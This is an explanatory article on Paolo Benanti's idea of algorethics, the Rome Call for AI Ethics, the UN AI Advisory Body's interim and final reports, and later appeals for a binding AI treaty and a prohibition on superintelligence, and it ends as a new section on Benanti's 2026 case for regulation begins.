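# Paolo Benanti, the UN AI Advisory Body and global AI governance

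## Benanti, algorethics and his appointment to the UN body (2020 to 2023)

Paolo Benanti is an Italian Franciscan friar and moral theologian who works on the ethics of technology. He teaches at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome and helped start the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a statement of principles that the Vatican promotes and that companies, governments and religious leaders sign voluntarily. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed him to the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a 39-member group that spent a year working out how the world might govern artificial intelligence. Benanti is best known for coining the word "algorethics", which refers to ethical principles expressed so that they can guide the design and operation of algorithms.

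It is unclear how much such principles can achieve alone. Companies can adopt them voluntarily, states can set up international institutions to study AI and coordinate policy, and legislators can pass laws with penalties. Benanti has been involved in all three, through the Rome Call, the UN body and two committees that advised the Italian government on AI.

### From engineering to the Vatican

Benanti was born in Rome in 1973. He dropped out of an engineering degree and joined the Franciscans. He has taught at the Gregorian since 2008 and earned his doctorate there with a thesis on the cyborg.

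Journalists usually call Benanti the Pope's AI adviser, and the Associated Press wrote that he "has the ear of Pope Francis". Benanti told Heuer (2025), in the interview *The Pope’s AI guru on the human impact of tech*, that the idea that he advised the Pope was a misunderstanding by the media. He said he was "only a consultant", a professor whom the Pope appoints to help with particular topics and who responds when the Holy See has a specific question. Some of his ideas did reach Francis. Heuer printed passages by the two men side by side, and Francis's 2024 speech on AI to the G7 group of rich democracies contains both "algor-ethics" and another of Benanti's phrases, the "techno-human condition".

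The Catholic news agency Kathpress still used the title under Francis's successor, describing Benanti as AI adviser to Leo XIV in *KI-Berater des Papstes* in September 2026. The title should probably be read in the same modest sense here. Leo has other sources of advice, including an AI commission that spans Vatican departments. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Pope Leo XIV* (2026) reports that the commission was created in May 2026.

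Francis established the RenAIssance Foundation in 2021 to promote the Rome Call, according to Vatican News (2024). The Foundation called Benanti its scientific director as recently as August 2026, in *Paolo Benanti to join UNESCO roundtable on plural intelligences and agentic AI* (2026). Fortune Italia's profile *La fabbrica (AI) di San Pietro* describes him as its leader, but its president is Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro.

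### What algorethics means

According to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Algorethics at the UN* (2023), Benanti coined the word "algorethics" in 2018 and used it in a book whose title sets it against "algocracy", or rule by algorithms. In May 2018 he gave a talk in Rome about creating a universal language that would make moral value understandable to a machine (Benanti, 2018, *Algor-Ethics*). In a passage that Heuer reprints, he argues that only humans perceive ethical value, while machines work on numbers, so somebody has to "transform moral value into something calculable".

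A bank loan shows what the translation might involve. In *Algorethics*, a speech to religious leaders in Bali, Benanti (2022) asked whether there was really no alternative to entrusting AI with decisions on jobs, loans and criminal proceedings. Suppose a bank's system estimates how likely each applicant is to repay, and the bank lends to anyone above 70%. An applicant at 71% gets the loan and one at 69% does not, although the system's margin of error is much wider than two points.

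The bank might begin from the moral value that nobody should lose a loan on a guess. Its engineers would then turn that value into a numerical rule. Whenever the estimate falls between 60% and 80%, the system reports that the estimate is uncertain, shows which facts most affected it, and passes the file to a loan officer, who decides.

The bank example is an illustration and does not come from Benanti. Peter Eckersley, then research director of the Partnership on AI, a group that includes large technology companies, made a related argument in MIT Technology Review's *Giving algorithms a sense of uncertainty could make them more ethical*. He argued that people want several incompatible things at once, so programming a single objective into a machine may be dangerous in high-stakes situations. He was discussing uncertainty about values, whereas the bank is uncertain about a prediction.

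Somebody still has to choose the band's limits. A band from 60% to 80% sends many more files to loan officers than one from 68% to 72%, so a bank that wants to save on staff has a reason to narrow it. The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) places responsibility on the people who design and deploy a system. Its sponsors want the principles to come from a wider consensus among politicians, UN agencies, researchers, universities and non-governmental organisations. Benanti's scheme is much less detailed on checking. The University of Notre Dame's *Algorethics*, the notice for one of his lectures, gives "competent and shared scrutiny" as the goal but doesn't specify who would inspect the bank's system or what would happen if they found the band too narrow.

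Benanti has also used the word to mean something broader than translation into code. In 2023 he told Jewish, Muslim and Christian representatives who had come together around the Rome Call that an engineer's ethic of standards and transparency is not enough. Designing a weapon well does not make it less dangerous. A driver who knows that a car's brakes work, or what a brake looks like, still has to decide where to go, and Benanti considers the destination the real question. He thinks the old wisdom of the religions can help people answer it.

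This is slightly at odds with the 2018 programme. Engineers can write a rule for uncertain loan applications, but a bank can't use a threshold to decide whether it should score people from their private messages at all. According to the 2023 account, people have to settle a system's purpose by argument before anyone makes a value calculable.

### The Rome Call and its signatories

The first signatories of the Rome Call, on 28 February 2020, were the Pontifical Academy for Life (the Vatican institute that drew up the document), Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government's innovation ministry. The text ends with six principles. *The call*, on the RenAIssance Foundation's website, restates them in plainer and sometimes stronger terms.

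| Principle | Rome Call (2020) | Foundation's website |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | AI systems must be explainable "in principle" | Everyone must be able to understand AI systems |
| Inclusion | AI must take account of all people's needs, so that everyone can benefit | AI systems must not discriminate against anyone |
| Responsibility | Those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and transparently | Someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does |
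| Impartiality | Nobody should create or act on bias | AI systems must not follow or create biases |
| Reliability | AI systems must work reliably | AI must be reliable |
| Security and privacy | AI systems must be secure and respect users' privacy | The same |

The differences matter in practice. A bank could satisfy the first version of transparency with a technical report that only its engineers can read, but the second would require an explanation that the rejected applicant could follow. On the day of the signing, the journalist Kahn (2020) pointed out in *In A.I., what would Jesus do?* that the sponsors had not specified whether a system must be explainable to its creators, its users, the people it affects, or all of them. He also noted that researchers disagree about how to measure reliability.

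The RenAIssance Foundation requires organisations that endorse the Call to make concrete commitments to apply its principles, promote them in their own field, report on what they have done, and give the Call visibility. In return, they get visibility and may join a network of like-minded organisations. The closest thing to a check is the reporting, which signatories do themselves. The Call's text does not provide for audits or penalties, and Benanti told Heuer that "we are not giving anyone a stamp of approval".

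A company could collect the good publicity from signing and carry on as before, which critics of corporate ethics codes call ethics washing. Kahn did not accuse the signatories of this, but he gave most of the grounds for doing so. He expected the Call to draw the same criticism as earlier charters, for being vague, impractical and "generally lacking enforcement mechanisms". Microsoft and IBM belonged to the Partnership on AI, which some critics had accused of using its influence to weaken government regulation. Kahn also observed that neither company had said whether it would police what customers ran on its cloud services, at a time when Microsoft had just won a large Pentagon contract. But Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in The Wall Street Journal's *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* (2020) that signing affirmed the company's commitment to develop and deploy AI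 "with a clear focus on ethical issues".

The Foundation takes no money from signatories because, as Benanti told Fortune Italia, that would be a conflict of interest. Research bodies and individuals fund its work through voluntary contributions. Benanti also denies that the Call was meant to serve as regulation. He described it to Heuer as a setting in which churches, states, universities and companies can define ethics for AI and then align their conduct with it. A company might, in his example, require its engineers to take ethics classes. He told Fortune Italia that the Call will have achieved its purpose when nobody needs it any more. Pegoraro made a bolder claim when the software company Salesforce joined. In the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025), he said the point was to translate ethics into practice and "not just a matter of stating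 abstract ethical principles".

Refusing the money protects the Foundation's independence, but it does not show that any signatory changed a product, which is the evidence needed to answer the objection. The ethics classes are the kind of result a voluntary charter can plausibly produce, but they fall far short of having an outsider examine a loan system. Benanti's better defence is that the Call was only ever a beginning. The original text supports this, since the sponsors wrote that legal regulations are indispensable "in some cases" and wanted new forms of regulation for technologies with a higher risk to human rights, such as facial recognition.

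The Call has kept growing. The Holy See Press Office (2024) reported that leaders of eleven world religions took part in a signing event in Hiroshima in July 2024, where Benanti presented an addendum on generative AI, which produces text and images. A few months earlier, he had told Fortune Italia that the principles now had to be applied to large language models because these interact directly with individual users, who need protection.

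### Soft law and binding norms

The Rome Call is an example of soft law, which consists of principles, declarations and standards that guide conduct without creating a legal obligation. Courts will not fine a company that signs it and then ignores it, though the company may face criticism in the press for breaking its promise.

A binding norm is a rule that states or companies are legally obliged to follow. The AI bill that Italy's cabinet approved in April 2024 proposed such rules. According to Fortune Italia's summary, anyone who used a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or recording) to impersonate another person would face one to three years in prison. The bill also gave one national agency the power to monitor AI and another the power to impose sanctions, whereas the Rome Call does not specify who checks compliance or what happens after a violation. The bill was not binding until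 parliament passed it, with amendments, in September 2025.

Benanti sat on both of the government committees whose work fed into the bill, one on Italy's AI strategy and the other, which he chaired, on AI and publishing. He called such work "prepolitical", meaning that experts analyse what is happening and set out options, but the decision belongs to politicians.

### The Advisory Body

In June 2020, Guterres announced that he intended to create an advisory group on AI cooperation. The announcement was part of his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, a plan for UN work on digital technology. He convened the group more than three years later. On 20 September 2023, before Benanti joined it, the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, used the term he had coined, "algorethics", in a speech to the General Assembly. She said governments must put algorethics into practice, and called for global governance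 mechanisms to make technology respect ethical limits.

Guterres announced the membership on 26 October 2023. The UN had chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, and gave the members twelve months to analyse international AI governance and make recommendations. They could not adopt rules or bind any government. The RenAIssance Foundation (2023) listed their immediate tasks as building a scientific consensus on risks, finding ways to use AI for the UN's development goals, and strengthening international cooperation. They were to deliver interim recommendations by the end of the year and a final report before the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024, where governments planned to adopt an agreement on digital policy called the Global Digital Compact.

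The Foundation and the Gregorian University wrote that the body had 38 experts. The UN's list from the day of the announcement, *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), has 39 names because it includes Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology.

The members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity. Omar Al Olama was the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, and Carme Artigas was Spain's secretary of state for AI. Zhang Linghan taught law in Beijing, and Jaan Tallinn had co-founded a centre in Cambridge that studies risks to human survival. Five members worked for technology companies: Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Sony and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anyone who distrusted Microsoft's signature on the Rome Call could have the same doubt about the seat held by Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer. But company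 staff were a small minority, and the body also included independent academics and digital rights campaigners.

Benanti appears on the list under Italy, as a Franciscan and a lecturer at the Gregorian, with no mention of the Vatican. His comment on the appointment, in the Pontifical Gregorian University's *UN Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, was pastoral and did not mention treaties or enforcement. He said he came from an institution that calls itself a "University of Nations" and hoped to see how its universality and its *cura personalis*, the Jesuit ideal of care for each person, could help different peoples develop and live together in peace.

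## What the Advisory Body said about principles, institutions and binding rules (December 2023 to September 2024)

The Advisory Body published its interim report on 21 December 2023, less than two months after Guterres announced its members. The report set out five guiding principles, for example that states should govern AI in the public interest and in line with international human rights law. It also listed seven functions that some institution, or a network of them, would have to perform, ranging from regular scientific assessment of AI to making sure that states and companies comply with norms. The Advisory Body did not propose an institution at that stage.

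### Binding norms in the interim report

The seventh function, the one that bears on binding rules, is headed "Compliance and accountability based on norms" in both the typeset and web versions of the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023). Two civil society groups, Global Partners Digital and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, used the same words when they summarised the functions in *AI Global Governance* (2024). Only the UN AI Advisory Body's (2023) press release, issued on the day the report was published, used stronger wording, listing "developing binding accountability norms" among the functions.

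The text under the heading is more cautious than the press release. The members wrote that they "cannot rule out" a need for legally binding norms and enforcement at the global level, and that non-binding norms could also play an important part. They were firmer when discussing the public interest, saying that self-regulation would not be enough and calling for binding norms that member states enforce consistently. These passages are compatible because a state can enforce its own AI law without a world authority, and the members left open only whether the world needed one. They did want a "new organizational structure" to take on coordination and supervision.

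The Advisory Body also estimated how long each job would take to set up. Scientific assessment could start within six to twelve months. Negotiating norms, including possible treaties, would take two to three years, and enforcement more than three. Even if governments had started when the interim report came out in December 2023, global enforcement would not have existed before December 2026.

Carme Artigas, who co-chaired the Advisory Body with James Manyika, took a harder line in public. At a summit in Dubai in February 2024, she said, "Whatever we do must be binding, otherwise it makes no sense." According to TIME, she was warning that such recommendations would lose significance unless they eventually became binding. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy and a fellow member, told the same audience, "We don't want to overregulate", but added that bad governance would make the public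 lose trust in AI.

That week the law professor David Kaye (2024) welcomed much of the interim report in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, an article for the website Tech Policy Press. But he wondered whether the members would take their insights "to their logical conclusions" or hesitate when the most powerful states and companies resisted.

### The gaps in existing governance

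The UN AI Advisory Body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. The report represents a majority consensus, and its opening pages state that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Its wording therefore does not necessarily reflect the personal views of Benanti, Artigas or any other member.

The members described a "global governance deficit". To measure it, they took seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN, such as the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the Bletchley Declaration from Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. They checked which countries had joined each one. Seven countries had joined all seven, and 118 had joined none. The 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the African group and 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the Western group.

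The first number is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of the seven initiatives was a statement by ministers of the seven G7 countries, so no more than seven countries could have joined all seven. The figure of 118 is better evidence, although the count left out regional agreements and the UN's own work, including a recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO adopted in 2021. It shows that those countries had little part in the negotiations among richer states, not that they had agreed to nothing on AI. TIME reported that Philip Thigo, a Kenyan government adviser and member of the Advisory Body, had told the Dubai audience that many countries in the global South had only the UN to turn to.

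The members also listed 27 instruments of the UN and related organisations that might apply to AI in particular fields. Of these, 23 were binding, including the Convention on the Rights of the Child and the Biological Weapons Convention. Another 29 documents dealt specifically with AI, and none of them was binding. So a lawyer who wanted to cite an international obligation against a harmful AI system had to interpret a treaty that was not written with AI in mind.

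The members wrote that compliance "often rests on voluntarism" and that "practice belies rhetoric". The Rome Call, whose signatories report on their own conduct, fits that description.

### Seven recommendations

The UN AI Advisory Body made seven recommendations to fill the gaps. Governments later set up versions of the panel and the dialogue.

| Recommendation | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Some 30 to 50 independent experts would report every year on what AI can do and what risks it poses, with extra reports on new dangers |
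| Policy dialogue | Governments, companies and civil society would meet twice a year to compare policies and share information about serious incidents |
| Standards exchange | Standards bodies and others would keep a common register of definitions and technical standards, and look for gaps |
| Capacity development network | Training centres around the world would offer expertise, data and computing power to officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs |
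| Global fund | Public and private donors would help countries that lack the means to use or build AI |
| Data framework | A UN process would draw up principles and model contracts for the data used to train AI |
| AI office | A small team in the UN Secretariat would support the other six and advise the Secretary-General |

Some of the seven proposals would be substantial undertakings. The members estimated that building AI capacity would require between $350 million and $1 billion a year. But none of the proposals would oblige a company or a state to change an AI system. For the data framework, the members specified that the results "need not be binding law".

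A diagram in both reports arranges the seven functions by institutional "hardness", a term that the members did not define and that Kaye took to mean a progression from soft to hard law. At the soft end, experts look ahead and build scientific consensus. In the middle, institutions reconcile standards, help developers work across borders, and pool data and talent. Toward the hard end, states report on themselves and review one another. The hardest function is making norms and holding people to them.

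The scientific panel belongs at the bottom of this scale, and the standards exchange, the network and the fund belong in the middle. The dialogue would rank a little higher because governments could report incidents there, but reporting would be voluntary and other governments would not formally review the reports. Nothing in the package corresponds to the compliance part of the seventh function.

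### An incident under the proposed system

Suppose a company sells an AI system that balances supply and demand on foreign electricity grids. The company sends out a faulty update, and two of the countries that use the system lose power for three days. Their regulators cannot find the cause because the model runs on the company's own servers.

The two governments could describe the blackout at the next policy dialogue, which might be almost six months away. The company's home government would be free to say nothing. The AI office would organise the meeting and could brief the Secretary-General. The scientific panel could use one of its extra reports to examine whether similar systems might fail the same way. The panel would have to rely on existing research and whatever the company chose to disclose, since the members did not propose giving it a right to demand records or test the model.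 The standards exchange might then identify that no standard covers updates to grid software.

This would be useful, because a third country that used the same system might hear about the blackout and switch to manual control. But none of the new bodies could inspect the company, order it to withdraw the update, or fine it. The company's home country could do so if its own law allowed, and the other two could ban the product within their borders. People who had lost money or relatives would have no new international body to turn to.

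In its interim report of December 2023, the UN AI Advisory Body wrote that the world must create capabilities to monitor and report threats to international stability and respond to them rapidly. By September 2024 it had scaled this back to voluntary sharing at meetings held twice a year.

### How the final report answered earlier criticism

Kaye's worry about enforcement proved justified. The members had written in December that the public interest required binding norms, but nine months later they recommended no mechanism for making or enforcing them. They mentioned such norms only in passing, outside the seven recommendations. A summary of their consultations describes voluntary labelling of deepfakes as insufficient without binding commitments, and in a passage on open AI models they called for "binding norms" for developers.

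The members did respond to some of Kaye's more specific complaints. Kaye had found it glaring that they never mentioned the UN's human rights office, and wanted them to press for it to have a central role. The final report gives the human rights office a supporting role, as one of several bodies that should help with standards and could lend staff to the AI office. Kaye had also faulted the members for overlooking the UN's principles on business and human rights, which they later cited as useful experience in dealing with companies.

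Kaye's complaint about antitrust law was harder to meet. The interim report had described power over AI as concentrated in a few companies, and he found it puzzling that the members did not consider competition policy, which exists to deal with that problem. In the final report they suggested a workshop on the subject and noted that competition policy remains a matter for national and regional authorities. That is legally correct, but it leaves the few governments that host the companies largely responsible for dealing with the concentration of power.

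GPD and ECNL had also objected that the interim report drew inspiration from institutions that govern nuclear weapons, finance and other fields without assessing how well those institutions worked or how such models would serve human rights. The members responded to the first point by discussing what AI governance could learn from past institutions, but they said little about the second.

### Why the members did not recommend an agency

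The Advisory Body's terms of reference allowed it to recommend the functions, form and timeline of a new international agency for AI. They also required it to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives", which left limited room for a powerful agency.

The UN AI Advisory Body decided against proposing an agency for the time being. Respondents to the interim report had pointed out that states would need treaty obligations before anyone could monitor or enforce them. The respondents also thought that nobody had yet made the case for giving an institution such powers over AI as a technology. Member states had shown little interest in "an expensive new organization", and the body's members wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

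The point about treaties is sound, but it is a reason to start with a treaty, and the members did not recommend negotiating a general one on AI. Governments' reluctance is good evidence that an agency was unlikely in 2024, but not that the world could do without one. Some of those consulted did ask specifically for a new entity with "muscle and teeth".

A survey for the Advisory Body offers some support for its caution. In May 2024 the UN technology envoy's office asked 348 experts from 68 countries how worried they were about various harms from AI. Some 78% were concerned or very concerned about damage to the reliability of information, and 75% about states using AI in armed conflict. Fewer than half were as concerned about AI systems acting autonomously in ways nobody intended, the danger most often used to argue for an agency with inspectors. However, the question covered only the following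 18 months, and the members had earlier estimated that setting up enforcement would take twice that long. The survey therefore provides little evidence about whether to start setting it up.

### The nuclear comparison

People who want an AI agency often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It helps countries with nuclear power and medicine, and in return they guarantee not to use the technology for weapons. The agency checks this with inspections and monitoring, and the Security Council may act against violators. According to the final report, 182 states have signed comprehensive safeguards agreements with the IAEA.

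The members thought the comparison fails in several ways. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials, and states control much of what is needed to produce it. AI is a loose term for many technologies, and its strongest capabilities are spread across companies as well as states. The members also expected AI weapons to be cheap to build and easy to hide, unlike nuclear weapons.

This argument is convincing for a small drone that picks its own targets. It is weaker for the most advanced models, and some of the evidence is in the final report. Two countries hold half of the world's largest data centres, and the members observed that advanced systems keep getting more expensive even as any given system gets cheaper. Inspectors monitoring the training of such models would therefore have fairly few sites to visit. Controlling a model after training is harder because, as the UN AI Advisory Body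 noted in the interim report, AI tools can spread around the world with a keystroke.

The members also described international bodies that put pressure on states in other ways. The International Civil Aviation Organization's standards work because countries can shut an airline out of their market. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, is not based on a treaty. Its members review one another, and a country or company that ignores its recommendations damages its reputation. Soft law can evidently have consequences when compliance is checked and others care about the result. A similar peer review for AI would have gone slightly further than the policy dialogue without needing a treaty. The members called the task force a useful template but did not include peer review in their recommendations.

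### Red lines and thresholds

A red line is a use or kind of AI that governments prohibit outright. During the consultations in early 2024, the UN AI Advisory Body asked what should trigger a red line and how anyone would police it. It suggested the ban on human cloning as a possible parallel.

The members made their clearest and strongest demand for a binding norm on weapons. In the final report, they wrote that machines should not make decisions to kill and that states need clear red lines, including one against relying on AI to select and attack targets autonomously. They noted that 120 states supported a new treaty on autonomous weapons and urged governments to follow up on calls to finish negotiating it by 2026. This demand is also outside the report's seven recommendations.

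For AI research in general they went only as far as saying that a red line "may one day be needed". They gave a ban on developing uncontainable systems as an example of what governments might discuss. If regulation had to be enforceable, some global mechanism might eventually become essential. The UN AI Advisory Body suggested three developments that could justify starting work on one:

- the prospect that somebody will develop AI systems that people cannot control or contain;
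- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, a company or a state;
- signs that AI systems have qualities suggesting the emergence of "superintelligence", which the members said was absent from the systems of 2024.

The members did not define these thresholds precisely enough for anyone to apply them. Two governments could disagree about whether the same model was uncontrollable, and the final report does not name a test or a body to settle the matter. The scientific panel could commission research on the question, but member states would decide whether to act. A country that hosts a leading AI company would have an obvious reason to say that the threshold was still some way off.

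The members also warned about timing. Because AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque, they said, governments that wait for a danger to appear may act "too late". They recommended continued scientific assessment and policy dialogue so that the world would not be taken by surprise. But a government that sees a danger coming may still have no legal power to stop it, as the two countries in the blackout would find.

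This objection applies less to the first threshold, since a mere "prospect" could prompt governments to act before anyone had built the system. The other two concern systems already deployed or already showing worrying qualities. States would then have to negotiate and ratify a treaty, and hire and train inspectors. The members' example of how such regimes develop is chemical weapons control, which began with the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 and led to a full convention in 1993.

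The members could have narrowed the gap without proposing an agency, by asking governments to start drafting the treaty obligations that enforcement requires or to agree in advance on who would decide that a threshold had been crossed. Either would have cost far less than a new organisation. By the interim report's estimate, enforcement without that preparation would begin more than three years after governments agreed they needed it.

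## Benanti's own statements on law and treaties (2023 to 2026)

Benanti does not appear to have commented publicly on the final report, and its disclaimer means readers can't assume he shared its caution about binding rules. But he has often talked about law elsewhere, starting while the Advisory Body was still at work. He has also signed two joint texts that go much further than the report. He co-wrote the first with 17 others and added his name to the second, so his individual statements are a better guide to his own opinions.

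### Europe's AI Act (December 2023)

In early December 2023 the Advisory Body met in New York while negotiators in Brussels settled the terms of the AI Act, the EU law that bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk. Pisa (2023) interviewed Benanti about the Act for the newspaper La Repubblica. Benanti said that Europeans should be happy because the law protected them. Pisa raised the usual objection that strict rules might stifle AI and leave Europe less competitive than the United States. Benanti replied that Europeans could not let something into their market without first assessing its risks, and that he did not mind if some technology arrived late as a result.

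He most liked that citizens could appeal, for instance over how somebody handled their biometric data. A hotel guest chooses when to show an identity document, but once every camera can recognise a face, he argued, it is no longer clear who owns that identity. A company that signed the Rome Call also promised to respect privacy, but the Call gives the guest nobody to appeal to if the company breaks its promise.

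Benanti expected American companies to obey the law because they would have two years to prepare and because companies such as Microsoft saw Europe as a very important market. He was less optimistic about the rest of the world. He said Europe's long tradition of rights gave its negotiators a basic agreement to start from, whereas at the UN, things that Europeans take for granted do not exist. He drew no conclusion about treaties from this, but it would make a global treaty seriously difficult to agree on. A treaty on facial recognition, for example, would need the consent of governments that use it on their own citizens.

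A few days later, in Vatican Media's *L'Intelligenza Artificiale sia al servizio del bene comune* (2023), Benanti said the Advisory Body's task was to describe the benefits and risks of AI and then offer a possible framework for international agreements based on shared values. He did not say whether those agreements should be binding. Pope Francis's peace message for 2024 called for a binding international treaty on AI. The Associated Press described Benanti and Francis as sharing a mission, but Benanti did not ask for a treaty in either of his December interviews.

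### The Council of Europe's convention (May 2024)

Benanti came closer to doing so the following spring in *Il giornalismo di fronte alle sfide dell'AI*, a talk at an Italian festival on sustainable development. He discussed a convention on AI that the Council of Europe had just agreed on, calling it the first international treaty on AI and human rights. He stressed that it was binding and described it as a first line of defence for human rights in an age of algorithms. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members.

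He also said that the Council had signed the treaty the week before, but its ministers had only adopted the text, on 17 May 2024. States could not sign it until 5 September, and it would bind only those that later ratified it. The convention also lets each state choose whether to apply its obligations directly to private companies or to deal with them by other measures, so a company might notice little difference.

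Benanti said it remained to be seen how far Europe could enforce its law on the big AI companies, because they are based outside the EU. He had been more confident when he commented on Microsoft five months earlier, and his argument then partly addresses this later doubt. The AI Act applies to anyone who sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the seller is based, so a company that wants European customers has a reason to comply. The company can also keep a product out of Europe, which is the delay he had said he could accept.

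Benanti thought good law would not be enough, because the main bottleneck was computing power. In his view, the United States controlled the best chips through the patents of one company, Nvidia, even when factories in Taiwan made them. Europeans would need to find an alternative before they could demand tools that matched the rights they professed.

He made a similar point about calling AI a common good. He feared that such declarations would lead to deep disappointment unless governments dealt with monopoly first. People had called the internet a common good around the time of the Arab Spring, when smartphones seemed to help democracy. He argued that, without global regulation, a few large companies then took possession of the internet, and by the 2021 attack on the US Capitol smartphones seemed to be the greatest threat to democracy. His current example was satellites. By his count, about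 18,000 objects were in orbit, and about 6,000 of them belonged to Elon Musk's Starlink, which planned to launch 40,000.

Benanti said that monopoly was always the enemy of the common good, a much stronger position on competition than the final report took four months later. He told the festival that Africans he met through his UN work were capable and keen to use AI but lacked the infrastructure. The Advisory Body's members shared this concern, and the proposed fund and training network were meant to address it.

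### The Rome appeal (September 2025)

On 12 September 2025 a group of experts in Rome published *Fraternity in the age of AI*, an appeal to Pope Leo XIV, world leaders and "all People of Good Will". They asked for a binding international treaty with red lines and for an independent institution with enforcement powers. The Italian text, *Fraternità nell'era dell'IA* (2025), specifies "coercive and sanctioning" powers.

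*Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025), another version of the text, lists 18 drafters and names Benanti as scientific coordinator. The others include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the musician will.i.am. Two more drafters, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane and the lawyer Jimena Viveros, had served on the Advisory Body with Benanti. Three of its 39 members thus asked for a treaty and an institution to enforce it a year after the body had declined to recommend either.

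| Subject | Rome appeal (2025) | Final report (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | A binding treaty that sets red lines for AI | A treaty on autonomous weapons, but no general one |
| Oversight | An independent institution with enforcement powers | No agency for the time being, only a small UN office |
| Uncontrollable systems | The law must prohibit building them | Governments might discuss a ban |
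| Superintelligence | No development without broad scientific consensus on safety and clear public consent | Signs of it could justify work on a global mechanism |
| Life-and-death decisions | AI must never make them, in war or in peacetime | Machines should not make decisions to kill |
| Testing | Compulsory independent tests before and during use | A shared register of standards |
| Monopoly | Nobody should monopolise the benefits | A workshop on competition policy |

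The two texts are closest on weapons and differ most on superintelligence, which the appeal describes as technology with the potential to surpass human intelligence. Under the report's approach, developers carry on until somebody notices a warning sign, and governments then consider what to do. The appeal would require developers to stop until scientists broadly agreed that they could proceed safely. This avoids the delay that weakened the report's thresholds, because the treaty would already exist when the dangerous system became possible. The appeal does not say who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, though the scientific panel recommended by the Advisory Body could at least report on what they thought.

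The ban on life-and-death decisions is also imprecise. The drafters named healthcare as one of the areas covered, but a hospital might use AI to rank the patients waiting in its emergency department and have a nurse who can change the order but almost never does. The drafters did not explain whether the AI or the nurse makes the decision in that case, and a treaty would have to specify this.

The group said equally little about how the overseer would work. In *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (2025), an article in the LeggeZero newsletter, one member suggested that a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency could inspect large AI laboratories. The Advisory Body had already examined that comparison and found it inadequate. The appeal itself does not mention the agency, so the comparison cannot be attributed to Benanti or the rest of the group.

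Even a strong overseer would miss some harms. In the earlier example, the company whose faulty update blacked out two countries had not built a superintelligence or a weapon, so inspectors could act against it only if the treaty also required the independent testing that the appeal demands.

The drafters worked through the appeal line by line, in discussions that LeggeZero describes as "at times heated", and debated what "superintelligence" meant. Nobody has published who argued for what, so it is unclear how much of the appeal is Benanti's. As scientific coordinator, he would probably not have put his name to a central demand that he opposed, and the appeal has no disclaimer like the one in the UN report. He therefore probably supports a binding treaty and an overseer in broad terms, but he may not have chosen the wording and might not have asked for the same things alone.

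### Superintelligence and the problem of trust

Benanti signed a second text the following month, a statement on superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute, AFP reported on 22 October 2025. The institute is a think tank whose president, Max Tegmark, had also helped draft the Rome appeal. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

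These conditions are almost the same as the appeal's, without the treaty or the overseer. The institute's announcement of the statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), cites a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. A poll is one way to measure public consent, but this one covered a single country and came from the organisation running the campaign.

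Three months later Benanti sounded much more doubtful about stopping AI development. In *Paolo Benanti*, an interview for the Catholic magazine Omnes, Navalpotro (2026) reminded him that scientists had once called for a moratorium on AI. He answered that too much money was at stake, and that China and the United States competed too fiercely to trust each other to observe one. Scientists used to share discoveries that benefited everyone, he said, but "today it's all about the race. If I win, you lose."

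A person can want a prohibition and still doubt that governments will agree to one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed both texts, read the October statement more narrowly, as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. That reading is hard to accept because the statement explicitly asks for a prohibition. The overseer in the Rome appeal is a better answer to Benanti's worry, since rival states that do not trust each other may still sign a treaty if inspectors can tell them when the other side is cheating. Benanti did not mention this in the interview, and said only that somebody must regulate the tension between the savings AI offers and its dangers.

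He was clearer about what to regulate. A coffee factory can use deep learning to pick out mouldy beans, even though nobody can explain how the system chooses, because at worst it throws away some good ones. The same kind of algorithm could decide which patient a hospital treats first. Benanti argued that the problem therefore lies in where people use an algorithm. The AI Act follows similar reasoning when it sorts many systems by use. The two joint texts fit this reasoning less well, because they would forbid superintelligence regardless of its intended use.

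### The case for regulation (2026)

Benanti made his fullest argument for law after Leo published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a teaching letter on protecting the human person in the age of AI. In *Protezione dell'uomo e regolamenti*, published on 26 May in the business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, Benanti (2026) argued against two objections to regulation.

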